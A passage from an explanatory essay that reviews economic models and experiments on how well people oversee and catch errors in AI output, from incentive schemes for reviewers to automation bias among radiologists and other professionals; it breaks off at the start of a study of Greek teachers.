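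These estimates are fragile. The success rates correspond to 17, 15 and 14 correct cases, so the detection rate depends on a difference of one case. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it, and the calculation subtracts part of that time to allow for using the interface. It also excludes cases in which the clinician overrode a correct AI answer, because the model does not allow for that outcome.

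The model implies that this clinician should work by hand. The data can't test this because the experimenters decided when the clinician saw the AI's predictions. Huang and colleagues describe the exercise as a way to map data to parameters, not as evidence for the model's causal claims.

### What it costs to keep someone vigilant

In Huang and colleagues' main model, the worker's stake in a correct result is fixed. An employer could try to raise that stake by paying more for accurate work, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

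*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a general model of a worker who checks an AI's output. The AI is wrong with probability p, and a worker who exerts effort e detects and corrects an error with probability q(e). The employer cannot see effort, so it pays R for each correct result. Extra effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so it raises the worker's expected pay at the rate R·p·q′(e), where q′(e) is the rate at which effort raises the chance of correcting an error. The worker stops adding effort when this gain falls to the marginal cost of effort.

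In a simple case, q(e) = e and effort costs e²/2, so the required payment per correct result is R = e/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Keeping effort at 0.8 takes a payment of 8 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 80 if it is wrong 1% of the time. The effort costs the worker only 0.32 in both cases. Most of the money is for results the AI would have got right anyway.

Rare errors also make vigilance less valuable to the employer. At a 1% error rate, effort of 0.8 prevents eight errors per 1,000 tasks. If the employer would otherwise pay nothing for checking, paying 80 per task makes sense only if each error costs it at least about 10,000. Judged by the cost of the worker's effort alone, checking is worthwhile once an error costs about 40. If an error costs between about 40 and 10,000, checking is worth doing, but the employer will not pay for it this way.

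More elaborate pay schemes don't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on observed accuracy and rises with it, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. This result covers random spot checks of ordinary output, since most of the output an auditor picks will be correct. For nonlinear schemes, however, the lower bound they prove on the pay needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, much more slowly than in the simple case.

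Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, describes three options for a rational employer: to delay adopting the AI, to accept the occasional failure, or to choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, also implies that a better algorithm can worsen the combined results of person and algorithm because the person puts in less effort.

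The paradox in the version by Yin and colleagues depends heavily on the assumption that payments cannot be negative. If the employer could fine a worker 80 for each wrong result, the incentive at a 1% error rate would be the same as before. A worker exerting effort of 0.8 would expect to pay only 0.16 per task in fines, so pay of about 0.48 would cover both the fines and the effort. Professional sanctions and malpractice suits work somewhat like this, but they have limits, because a missed error can cost more than any individual could pay and many people would refuse a job with such a risk. Still, the paradox should be weaker for a lawyer who could lose a licence than for an anonymous data labeller.

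Professional pride could also sustain some effort without extra pay. Wharton's summary states that norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails. That may be true, but a model of financial incentives cannot establish how people respond to norms.

### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus for each one the worker corrects. Workers cannot tell which tasks contain planted errors, so they have a reason to check every task. In the simple case above, effort equals the share of tasks with planted errors multiplied by the bonus, regardless of the AI's own error rate. With errors planted in 5% of tasks, a bonus of 16 produces effort of 0.8 and costs an average of 0.64 per task, plus the cost of preparing the errors.

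This seems the most practical answer to the paradox, but it can only make workers try harder. Yin and colleagues assume that workers are alike and that anyone who tries hard enough detects every error. The worker with ability 0.15 in Huang and colleagues' example misses 77% of errors even at full effort, and no bonus would change that. The planted errors must also resemble natural ones, or workers will learn to look only for the planted kind. Yin and colleagues used real survey and protein data in their tests but assumed how workers would respond to the bonus, so the tests do not show that real people would respond this way.

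Another response is to ask people to check less. Bastani and Cachon favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know which work to check. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people reduced their effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy in their analysis let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. People don't check the confident cases under this policy, so its safety depends on how accurate the AI's confidence is.

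Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes work by the economist Susan Athey on organisations that let AI overrule a biased manager. The manager can then do less damage but also has less reason to make an effort.

### The cost of verifying against the cost of automating

Huang and colleagues hold each worker's ability fixed. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, try to explain how an economy could run out of people with that ability. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) They compare two costs for each task:

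cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth is known / expert's experience

More computing power lowers the first cost but is not a factor in the second, the cost of verification. That cost depends partly on how long mistakes take to show. A compiler catches some programming mistakes in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to become apparent. Experience helps because an expert can anticipate the outcome. However, an expert who checks twice as fast and charges three times as much per hour makes verification more expensive.

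Catalini and colleagues consider a task safe to automate if AI can do it cheaply and people can afford to verify the result. A task that AI can do cheaply but nobody can afford to verify falls into the "runaway risk zone", where firms may still profit from deploying the AI because others bear part of the harm. Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow. They call the difference between the share of tasks that AI can affordably do and the share that people can affordably verify the "measurability gap".

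They also describe two ways in which automation could use up expertise. In the "Missing Junior Loop", firms automate the routine work through which beginners used to become experts. The stock of experience changes over time according to

change in experience = δ·(education)^γ·(routine work + σ·practice)^(1−γ) − d·experience

Here δ sets the speed of learning, γ is the importance of theory, σ is how closely simulated practice resembles the real job, and d is the rate at which experience is lost. Because the equation multiplies education by work, schooling doesn't help if routine work and practice both fall to zero. At a loss rate of 5% a year, half the stock of experience would then be gone in about 14 years. Bainbridge's concern about plants that relied on the skills of their first supervisors follows the same logic.

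This equation leaves out time spent checking AI output, so in the model a junior lawyer who reviews AI drafts all day learns nothing from it. That seems too pessimistic. The junior might learn less than by drafting, or learn different things, but how much less is an empirical question. Catalini and colleagues do allow for realistic simulated practice as a remedy, which AI could make cheaper.

The "Codifier's Curse" affects people who are already experts. Each time they correct an AI system, they create data that developers can use to train its successor. Experts as a group might prefer to withhold this knowledge, but each of them can earn money by selling it before someone else does. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) studies a related choice, whether a worker should train an AI "twin" that copies their personal style. The twin makes the worker more productive but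 could later replace them, so the worker has a reason to hold back.

The Codifier's Curse is a clearer threat to experts' wages than to oversight. If an AI system learns from corrections, it should make fewer of the errors that experts know how to catch. Oversight gets worse only if serious errors of other kinds remain and the experts who might have found them have left or were never trained.

### If AI makes checking cheaper too

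The most serious objection to all these models is that AI may improve checking as fast as it improves everything else. Catalini and colleagues anticipate this in an extension where firms can replace human verification with AI verification, whose cost falls as computing power grows. They respond that a system and its AI checker may share the same blind spots, and they assume that this makes undetected departures from what people want grow much faster.

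When an AI checker shares blind spots with the system it checks, the size of the problem depends on how many errors they share. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors and a human reviewer would catch 20 of them. An AI checker that is blind to 40 but catches 90% of the other 60 would catch 54. Relying on the checker alone would therefore catch more errors overall, but it would miss all 40 shared errors, of which the human might have caught eight. Whether this is acceptable depends on how harmful those errors are.

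Once a check becomes measurable, as a software test is, Catalini and colleagues count it as part of execution instead of human verification. This makes it partly true by definition that the remaining verification needs people. If AI turned most checks into automatic tests, the human bottleneck might apply to only a very small part of the economy.

Naito raises two other difficulties. The first is that a checker that can make mistakes needs checking itself, and a person who approves work because an unverified checker passed it has not really reviewed it. This is a strong point about accountability, but it does not show that fewer errors will be caught. The second is that the amount of review work may outgrow reviewers' capacity. If it grows by 30% a year, a tool that doubles reviewers' speed once will offset only 2.6 years of growth. If better tools increase reviewers' speed by more than 30%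 every year, reviewers never fall behind. Much of the disagreement is about whether review work or reviewers' speed will grow faster, and the answer could differ between software and medicine.

Lowering the cost of checking can lead workers to check more without making them better at it. If the cost were halved for Huang and colleagues' weaker worker, that worker would check at full effort, but the institution would still get only about 6.3, compared with 6.9 from manual work. A tool that raises verification ability does more. If it adds 0.35 to everyone's ability, a worker who starts at 0.15 goes from detecting no errors to detecting 42%, while one who starts at 0.65 goes from 49% to 59%. A tool whose warnings only an expert could interpret would help only the second worker.

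## Field experiments on which workers gain from AI

In Huang and colleagues' model, AI widens the gap between workers who check well and workers who check badly. The best-known workplace studies found that weaker and newer workers gained most, but those studies measured output, such as chats resolved or code submitted, not how well workers caught errors. In a trial with Kenyan business owners, who had to decide for themselves which AI advice to follow, the weaker owners did worse with AI than without it.

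These studies mostly used AI systems from 2022 to 2025, which are far behind current ones, so the effect sizes are out of date. The findings about who gained and why are more likely to still apply.

### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who got access to an AI assistant at different times. Access raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents became faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. According to *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the gain was up to 35% for the lowest fifth of agents and negligible for the highest fifth.

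The assistant was trained on successful conversations, so novices picked up the best agents' habits from its suggestions. The best agents had little to learn from it because it mostly suggested what they already did. Access was not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, randomly assigned access to an AI assistant in early 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results for 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. At the start of a chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Agents could send the draft with one click, edit it or ignore it, and they used it in about a fifth of chats.

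Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by about 8% and the length of the whole chat by about 1%. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but customers came back with the same problem within three days as often as before. Company rules limited what agents could offer, with or without the assistant.

Ni and colleagues also sorted agents into fifths by their ratings from before the trial. The table shows the results for agents who had the assistant.

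| Fifth of agents | Rating before the trial | Chats in which they used the assistant | Change in rating during the trial | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.18 | 39% | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second | 2.88 | 25% | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Middle | 3.27 | 22% | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 3.64 | 18% | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest | 4.01 | 18% | −0.16 | −0.28 |

Regression to the mean may explain why the assistant appears to have greatly helped the weakest agents and harmed the best. The last two columns are suspiciously alike. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so agents had an average of about 37 ratings each before the trial. By a rough calculation, luck alone would typically put an agent's average off by 0.3 points. Agents who land in the lowest fifth partly through bad luck tend to improve without any help, and lucky agents in the highest fifth tend to slip back.

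Comparing agents with and without the assistant inside the same fifth would remove this drift. Ni and colleagues adjust their regressions for each agent and each day but list no separate time trend for each fifth, so much of the drift may remain in their estimates. They also estimate that using the assistant in every chat would raise the lowest fifth's ratings by 2.14 points, from 2.18 to 4.32. It is hard to believe that a tool that drafts opening messages would lift these agents above the best agents, who averaged 4.01.

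The average effects do not have this problem. There is also some separate evidence of harm among the best agents, as the share of their customers who came back with the same problem rose by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once, because those who used it spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly later in the chat. The statistical evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a small decline among top agents, so some decline at Alibaba is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

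### Software developers

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three randomised trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials ran in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot only suggested code as a developer typed, whereas coding agents now carry out whole tasks.

The main measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before adopting. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot increased completed pull requests by about 26%. The margin of error runs from roughly 6% to 46%, and only the Microsoft estimate was statistically significant on its own. Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including that trial's incomplete data lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

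Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Pull requests there rose by 40% among junior developers and 7% among senior ones, and by 39% among newer staff and 13% among longer-serving staff. These differences were not statistically significant, so the abstract overstates the evidence when it says that less experienced developers gained more. A simpler comparison of developers who were and were not offered Copilot does show significant differences, but it reflects both the tool's effect and how many people took it up. By the end of the experiment, 82% of newer staff had tried Copilot, compared with 72% of longer-serving staff.

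In a later trial, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer over their tasks with AI tools in the first half of 2025, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers also greatly overestimated how much AI would speed them up, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

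This trial had no novices, so it cannot show whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts. It is also out of date. In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, but judged the results unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both margins of error include a slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of developers also did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the true gains were larger.

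METR, quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. Trials like this may become harder to run because they need people willing to work without AI.

### Writing and consulting tasks

Noy and Zhang (2023) tested ChatGPT on professional writing tasks. It made people write faster and better, and less skilled writers gained the most, according to the summary by Ni and colleagues. A writer with a set task and limited time can often use the AI's text with few changes, which narrows the gap between weak and strong writers.

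Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They call the limit of what AI does well a "jagged frontier", because an AI system may manage one task and fail at another that looks no harder. Cui and colleagues report that AI raised productivity in this experiment by 12–25% on 18 tasks designed to resemble everyday consulting. Weaker consultants gained more than stronger ones. Citing the same experiment, Ni and colleagues note that performance may fall when people use AI for tasks beyond the frontier.

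Consultants have no sign of where the frontier lies, so one who has just had good results from AI on several tasks has little reason to expect a bad result on the next. But a fall in average performance beyond the frontier would not show that weaker consultants lose more there than stronger ones. The Kenyan trial provides better evidence on that point.

### Business owners in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, from poultry farms to fast-food outlets. They randomly gave some owners access to a WhatsApp business adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five pieces of advice. The others received a standard business guide. Owners reported their revenue and profits in surveys before the trial and for two months after access began.

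The researchers detected no average effect. They then split the owners at the median of earlier performance, as planned. In the 2024 version, AI access lowered performance by about 8% in the weaker half and raised it by about 15% in the stronger half. The loss was statistically significant, but the gain fell just short of the usual threshold. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gives a loss of nearly 10% and a possible gain of over 15%.

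Regression to the mean is less likely to distort this comparison than Alibaba's, because the researchers compared owners with and without the adviser within each half.

Their explanation changed between versions. In the 2024 version, the researchers suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. Owners in both halves asked roughly one question a week, and human raters found no clear difference in the quality of the questions. The researchers therefore used a program that represents a text's meaning as numbers to measure whether each question was closer to one from a business in deep trouble or one from a business doing well. Weaker owners' questions were somewhat closer to the one from the troubled business, but the evidence was weak.

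If that account were right, weaker owners could get better results from AI advice than stronger owners on every kind of question and still end up worse off overall. For example, advice on an easy question might raise a weak owner's profits by 10% and a strong owner's by 6%, while advice on a hard question might lower the weak owner's profits by 15% and the strong owner's by 20%. If seven in ten of the weak owner's questions are hard, compared with one in ten of the strong owner's, the weak owner loses 7.5% on average and the strong owner gains 3.4%.

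The published version drops this account. It concludes that the split came from which advice the owners chose to follow, not from the questions they asked or the advice they received. The researchers give examples in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. All the owners received both generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, and ideas suited to their own business. Weaker owners were more likely to act on the generic ones, which often raised their costs or reduced their margins without bringing in enough new customers. Among the stronger owners, one who ran a cybercafe began renting out gaming accessories, and one with a car wash started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

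The new explanation matters more for oversight, because choosing among plausible suggestions is a form of verification. But it is an interpretation of what owners did after getting the advice, since the experiment did not assign them to follow particular suggestions. Weaker owners may have had poorer judgement, as the researchers believe, or they may have seen that a price cut was a poor idea but lacked the money for anything better. The 2024 version mentions that acting on advice may take capital. An experiment that gave some weaker owners cash, and others help with choosing among suggestions, could separate these explanations.

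### Whether the type of task explains the split

The Kenyan researchers propose that AI helps weaker workers on narrow tasks, where they can use its output almost as it is, and favours stronger workers on open-ended problems, where someone has to separate good advice from bad. AI may also narrow the gap between workers when they quickly learn whether its output worked.

This fits the main results, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing them, so the fit is not much of a test. The studies also differ in several other ways that could produce the same split:

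- The customer-support assistant learned from the best agents in the same job. The Kenyan adviser was a general model with a short set of instructions about local businesses, so it had no comparable stock of proven local practice to pass on.
- A customer-service rating cannot go above five, and Alibaba's rules limited what even an excellent agent could offer. Profits have no such ceiling, so strong business owners had more room to gain.
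- The Kenyan owners chose what to ask, whereas in most of the other studies the employer or researcher decided what people worked on.

Speed of feedback seems to be the weakest part of the explanation. A shopkeeper who cuts prices on an AI's advice sees the day's takings that evening, but can't separate the effect of the advice from everything else without knowing what would have happened at the old price. This remains a guess, because no trial described here varied the speed or clarity of feedback.

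Among software developers, the less experienced seemed to gain more at Microsoft, but the Kenyan researchers mention evidence that the most experienced benefit most from AI tools at Google. The explanation could fit both results, because a newer tool that writes larger pieces of code leaves more for the developer to judge. It would be more convincing if someone had predicted the reversal. A direct test would give the same people the same AI system for both kinds of work, such as writing an advertisement and deciding whether to advertise.

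In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude that simply combining a person with an AI system often gives worse results than the stronger of the two would achieve alone. Their evidence includes a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Most of those experiments used older, simpler systems, and their results varied so much that the average, as in the field trials, is a poor guide to any particular task. The finding also does not show which workers gain, because a weak worker can improve a great deal with AI and still do worse than the AI would alone.

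### Output gains and error-catching

Suppose an AI system answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A novice who would get 60 right alone copies every answer and gets 84. An expert who would get 85 right alone catches 8 of the AI's 16 errors and gets 92. The gap between their scores shrinks from 25 answers to 8, even though only the expert catches any of the AI's errors.

But novices might learn from using AI. Within four months, support agents with the assistant were outperforming agents without it who had been in the job more than twice as long. *Generative AI at Work* also presents evidence that the assistant helped workers learn. They may have learned to recognise bad suggestions, but a count of issues resolved does not measure that.

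The closest measure of error-catching in the Copilot trials is how often code compiled, meaning that the computer could turn it into a runnable program. At Accenture this success rate fell by about 17% while the number of attempts nearly doubled. Developers may have accepted more suggestions without reading them closely and relied on compiling to reveal the faults. That can be sensible, because the check takes almost no effort, but it catches only faults that stop the program from compiling. The rate did not fall significantly at Microsoft, where reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot. The higher approval rate could mean that the code was better or that reviewers were less strict.

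Cui and colleagues note that the reviewer is often a more senior developer. A tool that narrows the gap in output between junior and senior developers could therefore leave seniors with more code to review. In a hypothetical team, eight juniors and two seniors each submit ten changes a month, and the seniors review all of them. If output rises by 40% for juniors and 7% for seniors, the estimates for Microsoft, the seniors have a third more changes to review. Those estimates are noisy, and better code may take less time to review. Still, a company that counted only pull requests would record the juniors' gain but not the seniors' extra reviewing.

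For a more direct measure, Ni and colleagues used Alibaba's records to compare the problem that the assistant identified with the one that the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The best fifth of agents used the assistant's suggestion 19.7% of the time when the two matched and 15.5% of the time when they did not. The lowest fifth used it 40.4% and 37.0% of the time. The best agents accepted far fewer mismatched suggestions, but mostly because they accepted fewer suggestions of any kind. Ni and colleagues conclude that the data do not show that the best agents are better at detecting potential errors.

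That result is surprising if one expects good workers to be good checkers, but the measure is crude. An agent misled by the assistant might record the wrong problem, and this would count as a match. Many vague suggestions counted as mismatches, and a suggestion could name the right problem but propose the wrong remedy. All the agents were also fairly new, so even the best were not long-time experts. Experiments that plant known errors avoid most of these difficulties.

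A second Alibaba trial, in August 2024, had workers supervise an AI system that chatted with customers directly. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 workers, 302 of whom supervised the AI on routine chats while handling the other chats themselves. These supervisors could take over a chat at any time, and an algorithm also passed them chats when it detected that the AI was failing.

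Chats became shorter, but ratings fell substantially for the chats that the AI could handle. When the algorithm called in a worker because a problem was beyond the AI, the worker usually kept up the quality of service. When it called in workers because the customer was already frustrated, they did less well, sending fewer messages and searching less actively for a solution. Workers who stepped in earlier, on their own judgement, tried harder and limited the damage. Part of this difference may be due to the chats rather than the timing, since an angry customer is harder to satisfy whenever the worker steps in.

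Pay may have contributed. Alibaba paid workers a quality bonus for the chats they handled themselves but paid by volume for routine chats, whether the AI or the worker resolved them. The economic models would predict little effort on chats paid by volume. But pay cannot be the whole explanation, because the same terms applied to the technical problems that workers handled well.

The workers also gave more attention to the chats they handled themselves. Across all chats, the AI saved Alibaba time without materially changing the quality of service. The ratings do not measure how many of the AI's wrong answers the supervisors noticed, because a customer may give five stars to a polite reply that is wrong.

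## Experiments in which professionals review wrong AI advice

Researchers measure whether people notice an AI system's errors by showing professionals wrong AI advice and counting how many still reach the right answer. Most of these experiments involve doctors. Experts in them generally resist wrong advice better than beginners do, but expertise protects them almost completely in some experiments and not at all in others.

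### Radiologists given false suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what looked like an AI system. For each image, the system suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system was a simulation, so the researchers controlled when it was wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

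| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the share of errors each group caught. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. They caught more than twice the share that the inexperienced group did, but still missed over half of the errors.

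The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. A radiologist who always distrusted the AI could catch many of its errors, but would also reject more of its correct suggestions. The very experienced radiologists did not reject more correct suggestions, so they seem to have been better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

It also means a hospital might never notice the difference between the groups. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the main part of the experiment, these rates give an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced and 71% for the very experienced. If only 2% were wrong and the rates stayed the same, overall accuracy would be 78.5% and 81.6%.

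The experiment compared how radiologists scored with right and wrong AI suggestions, but not how they scored without AI. They probably scored higher with a right suggestion than they would have alone, so the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% overstates how much harm wrong suggestions did compared with having no AI.

Dratsch told RSNA that safeguards could include showing the system's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence for accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect.

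### Cancers that the AI did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested for omission errors as well as commission errors. They recruited ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience from the breast-screening programme of Britain's National Health Service. The readers examined 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, examined them again with a commercial AI tool while cameras tracked their eyes. The tool missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

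For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI in medical diagnosis. The comparison is between the same readers with and without the tool, so it measures the harm more directly than the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Sánchez adds that the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, which fits the attentional account of complacency.

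Part of the drop may reflect a general shift towards calling images normal, which also reduces false alarms. On one image, six of the ten readers marked a harmless area when working alone but only two did with AI, according to AuntMinnie. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found the same trade-off with another set of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists using a commercial AI system detected 75% of the cancers instead of 81%, but wrongly flagged only 14% of the healthy women instead of 33%. Many women would be spared needless follow-up, but some whose cancers the AI missed would be diagnosed later.

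### Junior and senior trainees

Training made a much bigger difference in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents (doctors training as radiologists) read 15 invented breast cases and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and each resident saw either a sound estimate or a badly wrong one.

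Residents in their first three years chose correctly 77.3% of the time when the AI's estimates were sound and 45.3% when they were wrong. Residents in years four and five, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose correctly 90.7% and 89.3% of the time. The junior residents' accuracy fell especially far, from 92% to 48%, when the AI gave a low risk for a cancer.

Even when the residents classified a case correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they followed the AI in choosing the next step 19.4% of the time. They also rated their trust in each estimate on a five-point scale. The senior residents' median rating dropped from 5 for sound estimates to 1 for wrong ones, while the junior residents' dropped only from 4 to 3. The junior residents apparently sensed that something was wrong but weren't sure enough to act on it.

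*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern among nine readers looking for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with no aneurysm as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

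These studies are small, with ten residents at each level in one and nine readers across three levels in the other. But they suggest that expertise may protect best against wrong AI advice when someone has already identified the evidence against it. That would explain why senior residents resisted wrong advice so much better than the veteran radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The residents read written descriptions of the images, so someone else had already found the suspicious features. A doctor who knows what those descriptions imply can see at once that a low risk estimate is wrong. With a real mammogram, the doctor first has to find the features, and the AI's suggestion may influence where they look and how they interpret what they see.

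### Physicians and a failing AI

The least encouraging result for experts comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), in which experience made no measurable difference. The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. But its answers were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

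The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants caught 58% of its errors there, while random guessing would have caught 50%. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a change.

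The experiment also tested cognitive forcing. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half, the cognitive forcing group, recorded their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. Participants in this group gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. They did not get worse at hearing murmurs, since their first answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks.

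Recording an answer before seeing the AI's did not improve the results. In the last block, participants who did so caught 52% of the errors, while those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%. Scores varied so much within each group of 24 that this gap could easily be chance, so the experiment does not show that cognitive forcing does harm.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that as participants kept disagreeing with a system said to be 96% accurate, they lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Cognitive forcing helps only if people will stand by the answers they wrote down, and being told that a system is highly accurate gives them a reason to abandon those answers.

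A hospital could still use the first answers to detect a failing AI. Suppose physicians are right 75% of the time on their own and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with the AI in about 30% of cases if it is right 90% of the time, and in 75% of cases if it is always wrong. A hospital that logged first answers could notice the increase even if no physician noticed the failure. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions.

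The finding about experience is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help. Only 11 of the 48 participants were experienced physicians, while 19 were residents and 18 were final-year medical students. The participants came from many specialties, and years in anaesthesiology may do little to help someone recognise a heart murmur. The analysis also accounted for participants' ratings of their own skill at listening to hearts, but self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test. A group of experienced cardiologists might have done much better.

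The AI also got worse in the same order for everyone, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. They meant this as an extra warning sign, but it may have confused people instead.

### Pathologists who split the difference

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI model. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

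The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test. Of 560 estimates made with AI, 38 changed from right to wrong, matching a wrong AI prediction, and 29 changed from wrong to right, matching a correct one. The paper's automation bias rate of about 7% is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was initially wrong. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

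AI advice still brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, even though harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones. This may be because the experts, on average, gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate (0.44 and 0.55 in a statistical model). Averaging two imperfect estimates usually reduces the average error, but it can also move an estimate to the wrong side of a threshold. For example, if the true figure is 28%, the expert's estimate is 30% and the AI's is 16%, the midpoint of 23% falls on the wrong side.

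In half of the trials, the experts had ten seconds per image. The time limit did not make harmful changes more common, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, by 28 percentage points on average instead of 19.

Experts with more years in the job relied less on the AI. This could have reduced its harmful influence, but it could also have made them ignore more good advice, and the analysis does not separate the two effects. Experts often disagree about tumour cell percentages, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

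### Teachers who could see the right grade

A person can know that an AI is wrong and still not overrule it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026). Each teacher saw a student's five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an algorithmic grading system had. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8; in the lenient version, only one was right, so it was 2.

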